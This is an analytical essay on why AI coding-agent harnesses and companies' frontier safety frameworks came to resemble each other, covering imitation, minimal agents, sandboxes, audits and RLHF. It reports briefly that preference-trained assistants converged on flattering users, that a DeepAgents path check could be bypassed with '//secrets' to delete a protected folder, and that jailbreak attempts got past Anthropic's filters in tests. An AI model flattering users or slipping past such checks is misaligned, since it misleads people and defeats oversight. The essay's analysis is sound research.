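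Direct reuse is easier to establish. DSH reuses only Pi's catalogue of model providers. This helps explain why both harnesses store model quirks as data, but not why they share the other four elements. Rombaut found a more extreme case in DARS-Agent, whose developers copied SWE-agent's whole codebase and added a search through alternative solutions.

Names and comments in the code can reveal diffusion. Claude Code lets users attach their own scripts, called hooks, to events such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool runs. By July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's event names almost word for word, including "UserPromptSubmit" and "SubagentStop", and added one of its own. Two teams could think of hooks independently, but they would be very unlikely to choose the same list of names. Codex also gained a feature that imports Claude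 Code's sessions and settings. Shared names make it easier for Claude Code's customers to switch, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use them.

Some developers say where they got an idea. When a model asks to replace a passage and gets the wording slightly wrong, several harnesses look for the closest match. In source code comments, OpenCode's developers credit Cline and Gemini CLI for its method, and Hermes's developers describe their version as "inspired by OpenCode". OpenCode and Hermes therefore can't be counted as separate inventions of the method.

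Shared file conventions spread in a similar way. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. All five can load reusable instructions from a folder called "skills". Copilot reads the instruction files of Claude Code and Gemini as well as its own, and Cursor now recommends AGENTS.md instead of its original format. But of 2,853 open-source projects that had configured at least one such tool by February 2026, only 158 had defined any skills. Developers may also keep skills outside their projects, but many projects apparently manage without them.

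Published advice can make designs alike even if the teams never read each other's code. Between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic published four articles on building agents. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Anthropic recommended a few well-chosen tools, described a lead agent that directs several workers, and anticipated many of the patterns the researchers later found. But some of Rombaut's agents date from 2023, so the advice can't explain all the similarities. Anthropic may also have been partly describing what other teams already did.

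### Were the teams independent?

All three studies record some borrowing, but two also make claims of independence that their own evidence undermines. The clearest example is DeepAgents, which Barbaste and colleagues say "independently converges on the very conventions this corpus documents". They list files named AGENTS.md and SKILL.md among these conventions. A team could decide that an agent should read a project's instructions without knowing about Claude Code, but a team that gives the file the same name as everyone else has almost certainly followed them. Dai says plainly that AGENTS.md spread by imitation.

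Barbaste and colleagues found parent agents handing work to sub-agents in so many separately developed harnesses that they call it "strong evidence of convergent evolution". Yet they also report that OpenHands' tool for handing over work looks conspicuously like Claude Code's, and that Hermes took its instructions for a lead agent from OpenClaw. Anthropic had also published an article about the same arrangement. In addition, they define sub-agents very broadly, counting any case in which one agent starts another. The number of independent cases is therefore well below the number of harnesses, although the records don't allow a precise estimate.

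In five of the 13 agents Rombaut examines, the model can edit a file by supplying a passage of existing text and its replacement. Rombaut calls this notable because the agents "were developed independently", and suggests that their developers all discovered that exact replacement is more reliable than referring to line numbers. But OpenHands, SWE-agent and Agentless all call the tool "str_replace_editor", which three teams are unlikely to have chosen separately. Agentless uses it when running Anthropic's models, so Anthropic may be the common source. Later in the paper, Rombaut leaves open whether the agreement came from discovery or imitation.

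### What the harnesses all lack

Barbaste and colleagues also found that none of the 11 harnesses runs on a general agent framework such as LangGraph, a library of ready-made parts for building agents. The harnesses find code with methods such as searching for exact words, and none compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning.

These absences show that an agent can work without a framework or embeddings, but one working agent without either would be enough to show that. They don't show that either would make an agent worse, and some systems do use them. In Rombaut's sample, Moatless Tools lets the model search code by embeddings, and Prometheus runs on the LangGraph framework. DeepAgents, in Dai's sample, also runs on LangGraph.

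The absences may also have a common cause. In its articles, Anthropic warned against general frameworks and favoured searching files as needed, though it accepted that a prepared index could sometimes help. A team that followed this advice would have left out both the framework and the index without testing either.

The result depends on what counts as a framework and as code search. OpenCode uses a library from Vercel to receive the model's replies and pass on its tool calls, but Barbaste and colleagues don't count this as a framework. Hermes and OpenClaw offer optional extensions that use embeddings to search past conversations, but the claim covers only code search. To find out whether embeddings help, researchers would have to compare a harness's results with and without them, using the same tasks and model.

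### Agents without the usual parts

Small agents are better evidence than large ones of which parts a coding agent strictly needs. The core of mini-SWE-agent, by the team that made SWE-agent, is about 100 lines long. It runs the model's shell commands and keeps everything in one growing list of messages. It has no sub-agents, summaries or memory between sessions. By default, its only safety measures are limits on things like time, cost and the number of steps.

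Even so, it solved more than 74% of the 500 human-reviewed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the parts it lacks can't be strictly necessary for the tasks it solved. The missing parts include the four that Rotifer's blog post called necessary: lasting memory, a way to add tools while the program runs, self-improvement and a safety check before dangerous actions.

The 100 lines leave out much of the code the agent relies on. The shell gives it programs for reading, searching and changing files, and another library handles communication with the model. The agent's success shows that a harness doesn't need its own versions of these programs, but the agent still needs some way to act on the project and see the results.

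Agentless uses a fixed series of steps, described by Rombaut, instead of the loop. The program first prompts the model to identify which files are likely to contain the bug, then which parts of those files, then which lines. By default, it then has the model generate 20 possible repairs independently and chooses one by majority vote. The model never selects the next step or receives feedback on whether a repair failed.

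Agentless can fix real bugs without a loop, so a loop isn't necessary for that kind of work. But its designers could plan the steps in advance because every task starts with a bug report and ends with a repair. Planning ahead would be much harder for a task like finding out why a website is slow, because each measurement determines what to check next. A loop may be necessary for tasks like that, and Agentless isn't evidence against this.

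Other parts have counterexamples too:

| Part | Systems that work without it | What they do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of old history | Prometheus, AutoCodeRover | Keep separate, resettable records for different steps, or limit the number of searches |
| Sub-agents | Aider, mini-SWE-agent | One agent does all the work |
| Memory between sessions | SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover | Start each task afresh |
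| Special tools for editing files | mini-SWE-agent | Edit files with shell commands |
| A built-in sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach | Pi, Aider | Leave isolation or supervision to the user |

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and mini-SWE-agent crashes if its history grows beyond that. An agent therefore has to keep its history within the window, which it can do by summarising, starting a fresh record or finishing soon enough. Rombaut concludes that some way of compressing the history is essential for all but trivial tasks, but mini-SWE-agent has solved many non-trivial tasks without one. As windows grow, more tasks will fit without summarising or starting a fresh record.

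### Changing the harness but not the model

To measure how much a part helps, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks with different harnesses. If mini-SWE-agent and a larger harness run different models, the difference in their scores could come from the harness or the model.

Dai cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 percentage points, or 75 of the 500 tasks. Harness design can have a large effect, but the difference in scores doesn't show which parts are responsible.

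Barbaste and colleagues report that *Agentic Harness Engineering* started with an agent that had only a shell, much like mini-SWE-agent, and automatically improved the harness based on how the agent performed. When Lin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tested the components separately, new tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the steps of the loop) accounted for the improvement, while the new system prompt alone did not. The improved harness also helped models from other families.

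These parts improved an agent that could already do some of the tasks, so the result supports practical rather than strict necessity. The result may also overstate the value of memory for other work. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, so notes from one task could help with another in the same project.

Not every habit of successful agents causes their success. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 attempts at the 500 tasks by 19 agents, which combined eight harnesses with 14 models. Agents that gathered information before editing and spent more effort checking their work succeeded more often. But Rombaut describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which telling agents to write tests, or not to, changed the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. The two findings may differ because better models are more inclined to check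 their work, or because agents can check a repair by running existing tests instead of writing new ones.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the model mattered more than the harness. Agents with the same model succeeded and failed on the same tasks far more often than agents with the same harness, and the gap between harnesses shrank as models improved. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both used SWE-agent to try to fix a one-line bug, taking 37 and 36 steps. Claude fixed it with one edit, while GPT-4 edited the code many times, made 28 syntax errors and failed.

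This need not conflict with Dai's view that the harness increasingly limits what agents can do, because Dai was writing about models of similar ability, whereas Mehtiyev and Assunção's sample included both strong and weak ones. Their eight harnesses were also all entries on a public leaderboard, so teams had presumably made sure that each had the parts it needed. Comparing them would therefore tell us little about how much a harness needs those parts.

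### Parts that depend on the model

The history of DeepAgents fits Mesh Intelligence's suggestion that better models might not need some of the shared parts. DeepAgents originally gave every model a tool for writing and updating a plan. Dai reports that its developers later removed the tool from the standard setup and kept it as an option for one model. They also deprecated the instructions they had written for all models. These decisions show that the developers no longer thought every model needed the help, though Dai does not report how the changes affected performance.

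Instructions to the model have changed for similar reasons. Barbaste and colleagues found that six harnesses told the model not to do more than the user had asked, and they treat this as a lesson that six teams learned independently. But models from different companies share many habits, so the teams may all have been correcting the same habit. OpenAI has dropped the instruction from its newest prompts for Codex.

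Another agreement broke down within three months. In April 2026, Barbaste and colleagues thought that every prompt that mentioned git, the standard system for recording changes to code, told the model not to save changes to a project's history without permission. In fact, OpenHands had never had this ban. By July, Mistral's agent had replaced it with instructions for how to save changes, and the newest Codex prompts didn't mention the subject. In April, a reader could easily have mistaken the ban for a permanent requirement, when it reflected how far developers trusted the models at the time.

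Training can also create a requirement. Suppose two formats for editing a file are equally good. In format A, the model quotes the old text and writes its replacement. In format B, it writes a patch that marks which lines to remove and add. A company trains its model by reinforcement learning in a harness that accepts only format A. Attempts with well-formed edits score higher, so the model becomes very reliable at producing them, but it gets almost no practice with format B.

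Suppose a model trained on format A writes 99% of its edits correctly in that format and 90% in format B. If a task takes 20 edits and one bad edit ruins it, the model will complete 82% of such tasks with format A and only 12% with format B. For this model, format A is practically necessary. A model trained on format B would need format B instead, although neither format is better for the task itself.

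Several harnesses already adapt to such differences. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode lets OpenAI's GPT models edit only through a patch format modelled on the one in Codex, while other models get a tool that replaces text. Aider chooses among 13 formats according to the model. These choices show that developers think the format matters, but not how much of the difference comes from training. Measuring that would require training copies of one model on different formats and testing each copy on all of them.

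Once a format is common, the need to use it can sustain itself. Companies train models on the format because popular harnesses use it, and new harnesses adopt it because models are already trained on it. The format would then be necessary only as a shared convention, like the symbol "5" for the number five.

### Safety, recovery and cost

Most of the code in a large harness serves purposes other than helping the model finish its task. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for its terminal, web and desktop programs and its tools for outside developers. Other code limits damage, recovers from failures or reduces costs. A benchmark that scores only whether tasks are finished can make all of this code look unnecessary.

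Suppose an agent without a sandbox deletes something important in one task out of every 2,000. A test of 500 tasks would have a 78% chance of including no such accident, so the agent might score the same with or without a sandbox. But a developer who gave it 20 tasks a day could expect an accident about every 100 days. The sandbox may therefore be necessary for anyone who wants to leave the agent unattended, even though it doesn't help the agent fix bugs.

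Designers disagree about who should provide this protection. Codex has a built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows. Pi has none, and its documentation says a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi users can instead run the whole agent inside a container, a separate environment that restricts what programs can reach. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents, all built for benchmarks, use containers as their main protection. Isolation may be necessary for unattended work even if the harness itself doesn't have to provide it.

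A harness can also have a safety feature that doesn't always work. Dai found that DeepAgents could let an agent delete a protected folder, "/secrets", if the agent wrote the name as "//secrets". The operating system treats the two names as the same folder, but the harness compared them as text and so treated them as different. A survey of which harnesses have deletion rules would have included DeepAgents, even though its rule could fail.

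Recovery features matter most on long tasks. If a computer crashes an hour into a job, a harness with a complete record can continue from where it stopped, while one without a record has to start again. On a two-minute task, starting again loses little work. Recovery code can also do harm. Dai describes a fault in Pi that could cause it to treat a temporary limit on requests as a sign that the history was too long. Pi would then replace the history with a summary, permanently losing the original, when waiting and trying again would have been enough.

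The effect of cost on design is clearest in how harnesses arrange their prompts. Model providers can reuse work from an earlier call if the new prompt begins exactly the same way, which makes the new call cheaper. Claude Code and OpenHands therefore put fixed instructions first and changing information after them. Hermes includes the date in its prompt but not the time, so that the beginning doesn't change every minute.

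Barbaste and colleagues say that the OpenHands team arrived at this arrangement independently of Claude Code. Even if they did, both teams were responding to the same provider rule for reusing prompts. An agent with its instructions in a different order could fix the same bugs, but it would cost more to run as long as providers keep that rule.

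## Why did AI companies adopt similar safety practices?

The origins of safety practices are easier to trace than those of the parts of coding agents, because AI companies publish and date their policies and sometimes thank the people who inspired them. The best-documented practice is the frontier safety framework, a company's published rules for handling severe risks.

### What the frameworks share

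Most frameworks rely on if-then rules. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability calls for stronger protection. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company has to add safeguards against misuse and protect the model's weights from theft. If the company can't do this, it is supposed to delay the release or stop development.

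METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It looked for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
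| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates. The three elements that all twelve companies share are also among the easiest to satisfy. When METR first made the comparison, in August 2024, it found capability thresholds in all three frameworks it had to study, but three of the nine frameworks that came later have none.

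The companies mostly worry about the same dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, is an exception. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outcomes. Cohere excludes AI systems that copy themselves because it considers the research on that risk immature.

### Where they differ

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% if the framework deals with the subject as well as possible.

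| Company | Overall | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

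A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

These scores show that companies listed under the same commitment can differ widely in how much they specify. METR counts xAI among the 11 companies that commit to securing their weights. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures, because it says that it has appropriate standards but not what they are. Amazon, which gives nearly three pages of details such as its encryption methods, got 74%. This is another example of the problem of specificity, because the companies agree that weights need protection but not on how to protect them.

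Thresholds differ in substance too. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

Companies also compare their models with different baselines. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI and Meta each build one that is equally good at it. OpenAI's model would cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Meta's model might not cross Meta's, because Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" the attack, and the rival's model already enables it.

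The scores measure what companies have written, so a company with good private practices and a vague document would do badly. Stelling and most of the other researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though it considered more than the frameworks. The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, but the companies' own documents show clear differences in security measures and thresholds.

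### How the frameworks spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach, and both used the same name for it. Publication dates alone could wrongly suggest that Anthropic thought of it first, because LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* page dates the forum's link to ARC Evals' proposal to 28 September.

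OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged both companies to do so, as it had hoped. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the commentator Zvi, who is critical of its later changes, gives it the same credit in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Imitation was probably not the only cause, since the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

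In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies joined later. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks that September, so at least eight of the twelve companies published theirs after promising governments that they would.

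Laws covering these practices came next. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, that requires a framework. California's SB 53, which became law that September, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the company's approach to thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights, all subjects that companies were already writing about. According to Anthropic, the voluntary policies helped inform these laws.

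Anthropic then loosened its policy. The old version required it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The latest step is a White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards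 for those controls are due a month later. The companies have not set a deadline for completing the audits.

| Date | Step | What kind of influence it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ARC Evals proposes responsible scaling policies | Advice |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first policy | Adoption of that advice |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks | Imitation, with some government pressure |
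| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make commitments in Seoul | Promise |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice | Voluntary code backed by law |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause | Weaker promise |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Promise |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for hiring auditors | Promise with a date |

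The twelve frameworks therefore have one main origin. Their agreement is evidence that companies found these practices acceptable, but it is hardly better evidence that safety requires them than Anthropic's adoption alone was.

### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. Competition is one possible reason, because it drives out designs that work badly. DiMaggio and Powell described three other pressures that can make organisations similar without making them better at their work, and called the result institutional isomorphism.

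The first pressure is coercion by governments and others that an organisation depends on. For example, manufacturers install pollution controls because regulations require them. SB 53 coerces AI companies in this way, and the EU's code comes close to doing so.

Coercion can also be informal. The White House accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, which gives companies a reason to cooperate while they can still influence the rules.

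The audit deadline shows how quickly this pressure can produce agreement. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) at only 10% each on external audits. If all six companies keep their promise, each will have an external auditor by January 2027. Someone who surveyed them then without knowing about the accord might conclude that each company had independently found audits necessary.

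Imitation is the second pressure, and DiMaggio and Powell expected it to be strongest when organisations don't know which methods work. For example, Japan's government sent officials abroad in the late nineteenth century to study foreign institutions, and modelled its navy and postal system on Britain's. AI companies face a great deal of uncertainty about which safety methods work. Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, and says the science of testing is often unable to establish whether a model has crossed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says there are no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A company that can't judge a framework by its results may reasonably start from one that a respected competitor already uses.

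Some of the wording looks borrowed. Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon uses "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic and G42 both say they will seek outside expertise for "capability and safeguards assessments". Two companies would be unlikely to choose such similar phrases without having seen each other's documents or shared an adviser, though the phrases are less distinctive than the names that Codex took from Claude Code.

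The third pressure is professional norms, which spread as people train together, change jobs and consult the same experts. METR publishes example frameworks and offers to help companies that are considering one. SaferAI worked on G42's framework and then graded all twelve frameworks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Ideas could have spread through these contacts, but this doesn't show how much of any framework came from them.

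Companies can also converge on weaker commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them take competitors' behaviour into account when deciding which safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends the idea, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues answer that if one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others.

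Whichever side is right, three leading companies have converged on a way to relax their safeguards, and nobody would conclude from this that safety requires relaxing them. Their convergence on a practice that sounds safer is no better evidence that safety requires that practice.

### Do similar hazards call for similar measures?

The best alternative explanation is that the companies face the same hazards and sensibly arrived at the same protections. A company can't respond to a model's dangerous ability without testing for it. It also needs a threshold, or some other rule, to decide when the results should change its plans. Safeguards on a released model can block dangerous requests, but METR points out that someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so a company that relies on them also needs to keep the weights secure.

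Older industries take similar precautions. Aircraft manufacturers test their designs before passengers fly in them, and laboratories handle more dangerous microbes under stricter containment. Anthropic compared its first policy to safety testing in the car and aviation industries, and modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels.

This reasoning is persuasive, but like Rotifer's reasons for its four parts, it doesn't become stronger when more companies agree with it. The resemblance to biosafety levels adds little evidence, because Anthropic borrowed the idea from them. Aviation and nuclear power provide better evidence because engineers in the two industries worked with very different machines, though their regulators could also learn from each other.

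If the hazards had determined the frameworks' contents, we would also expect AI companies to have adopted more practices from older industries. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long used board risk committees, dedicated risk officers and internal audits. But the median AI company scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit. None stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

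Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet, which could explain why the frameworks lack probabilities. But any company can appoint a risk officer, so a lack of methods doesn't explain why risk officers are missing too. Companies may have such arrangements without mentioning them in their frameworks. Still, the published frameworks resemble one another more than they resemble the rules of industries with comparable hazards, which fits imitation better.

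The hazards companies face still explain some of the pattern. Cohere and NVIDIA, which were not among the leading developers of the most capable models, wrote frameworks that emphasise the risks of particular uses, while most other frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. We would expect this kind of difference if companies fitted their frameworks to their own hazards, but not if they simply copied one another.

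Some protections also make sense only for certain products. A company that publishes its model's weights can't rely on keeping them secret, so it has to make the model safe before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Weight security is therefore necessary at most for companies that keep their models closed, or for the period before an open model's release.

### Companies further from the source

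Chinese developers could provide more independent evidence, since they work under a different government and compete partly in a different market, but so far they provide little. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and Minimax and 01.AI joined later, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three, along with France's Mistral, among the companies that had not published a framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

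In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for frontier AI risks. It sets "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. These resemble the thresholds in Western frameworks, but several of those frameworks had been public for more than a year by then, so the resemblance can't establish that anyone came up with the idea independently.

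DeepSeek and Alibaba have released highly capable models without a published safety framework, so a company doesn't need one to build and sell such models. This doesn't show that the models are safe, or that these companies do no safety testing.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is another practice that AI companies share, and its origin is even easier to trace. A model writes two answers to the same request and a person chooses the better one. After many such choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

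eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

An answer with a score of 2 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. The developers then use these scores in reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

Researchers had trained machines on human judgements before, but the versions AI companies use descend largely from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), a paper by six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and used it to train ChatGPT. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic therefore share this method partly because each employed some of the people who developed it.

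Unlike the frameworks, RLHF has direct experimental support. In 2022 OpenAI compared language models with and without RLHF. People preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the RLHF model's answers about 85% of the time.

RLHF isn't strictly necessary for training a useful assistant, though. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the same year, Meta and its collaborators trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no human comparisons. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the rest.

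Companies that share a training method can also share its faults. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so training on their choices can reward flattery. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found flattery in five assistants from three companies. The assistants had converged on flattery much as the companies had converged on the method, even though a good assistant doesn't need to flatter users.

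### Does any of it reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have shown that companies with frameworks cause less severe harm than companies without them. The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the frameworks work. Suppose a framework cuts a company's annual chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. If twelve companies each operate for three years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 83% if their frameworks work and 70% if they don't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

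The alternative is to examine each step between a safety framework and the harm it is meant to prevent. The framework first has to change what the company does. Anthropic says its policy did, because the company had to develop better filters for dangerous requests to meet its own standard for protecting more capable models. It first applied that standard in May 2025. This account is plausible and comes from people who were there, but they can't know what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

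Other companies' records are less encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on securing model weights, one of the most widely shared elements of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. A month later, xAI published the final version of its framework, without the specific thresholds it had included in a draft. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

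The safeguards also have to work, and there is some experimental evidence that one of them does. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters that check both requests and answers for dangerous material, using 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Without the filters, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. This is a useful ablation because only the safeguard changed. In a public contest soon afterwards, a few people still got past the filters at every level. The results support using this safeguard against this kind of misuse, but they aren't evidence about the rest of the framework.

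Blocking an answer reduces harm only if the answer would have helped someone do harm. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but says the results remain ambiguous and that stronger models are available by the time such long studies end.

The evidence for other practices is even weaker. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible", so no framework can yet provide that level of security. Audits could reveal whether companies keep their promises, but the yearly reviews in Anthropic's earlier policy covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. A company could pass such a review even if its procedures did nothing to reduce risk.

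The White House accord will make audits more common but not much easier to evaluate. If some of the accord's six companies hired auditors a year before the others, researchers could compare how many unsafe releases or broken commitments each group had during that year. But all six have the same deadline, so researchers will only be able to compare them with companies outside the accord, which differ from them in many other ways.
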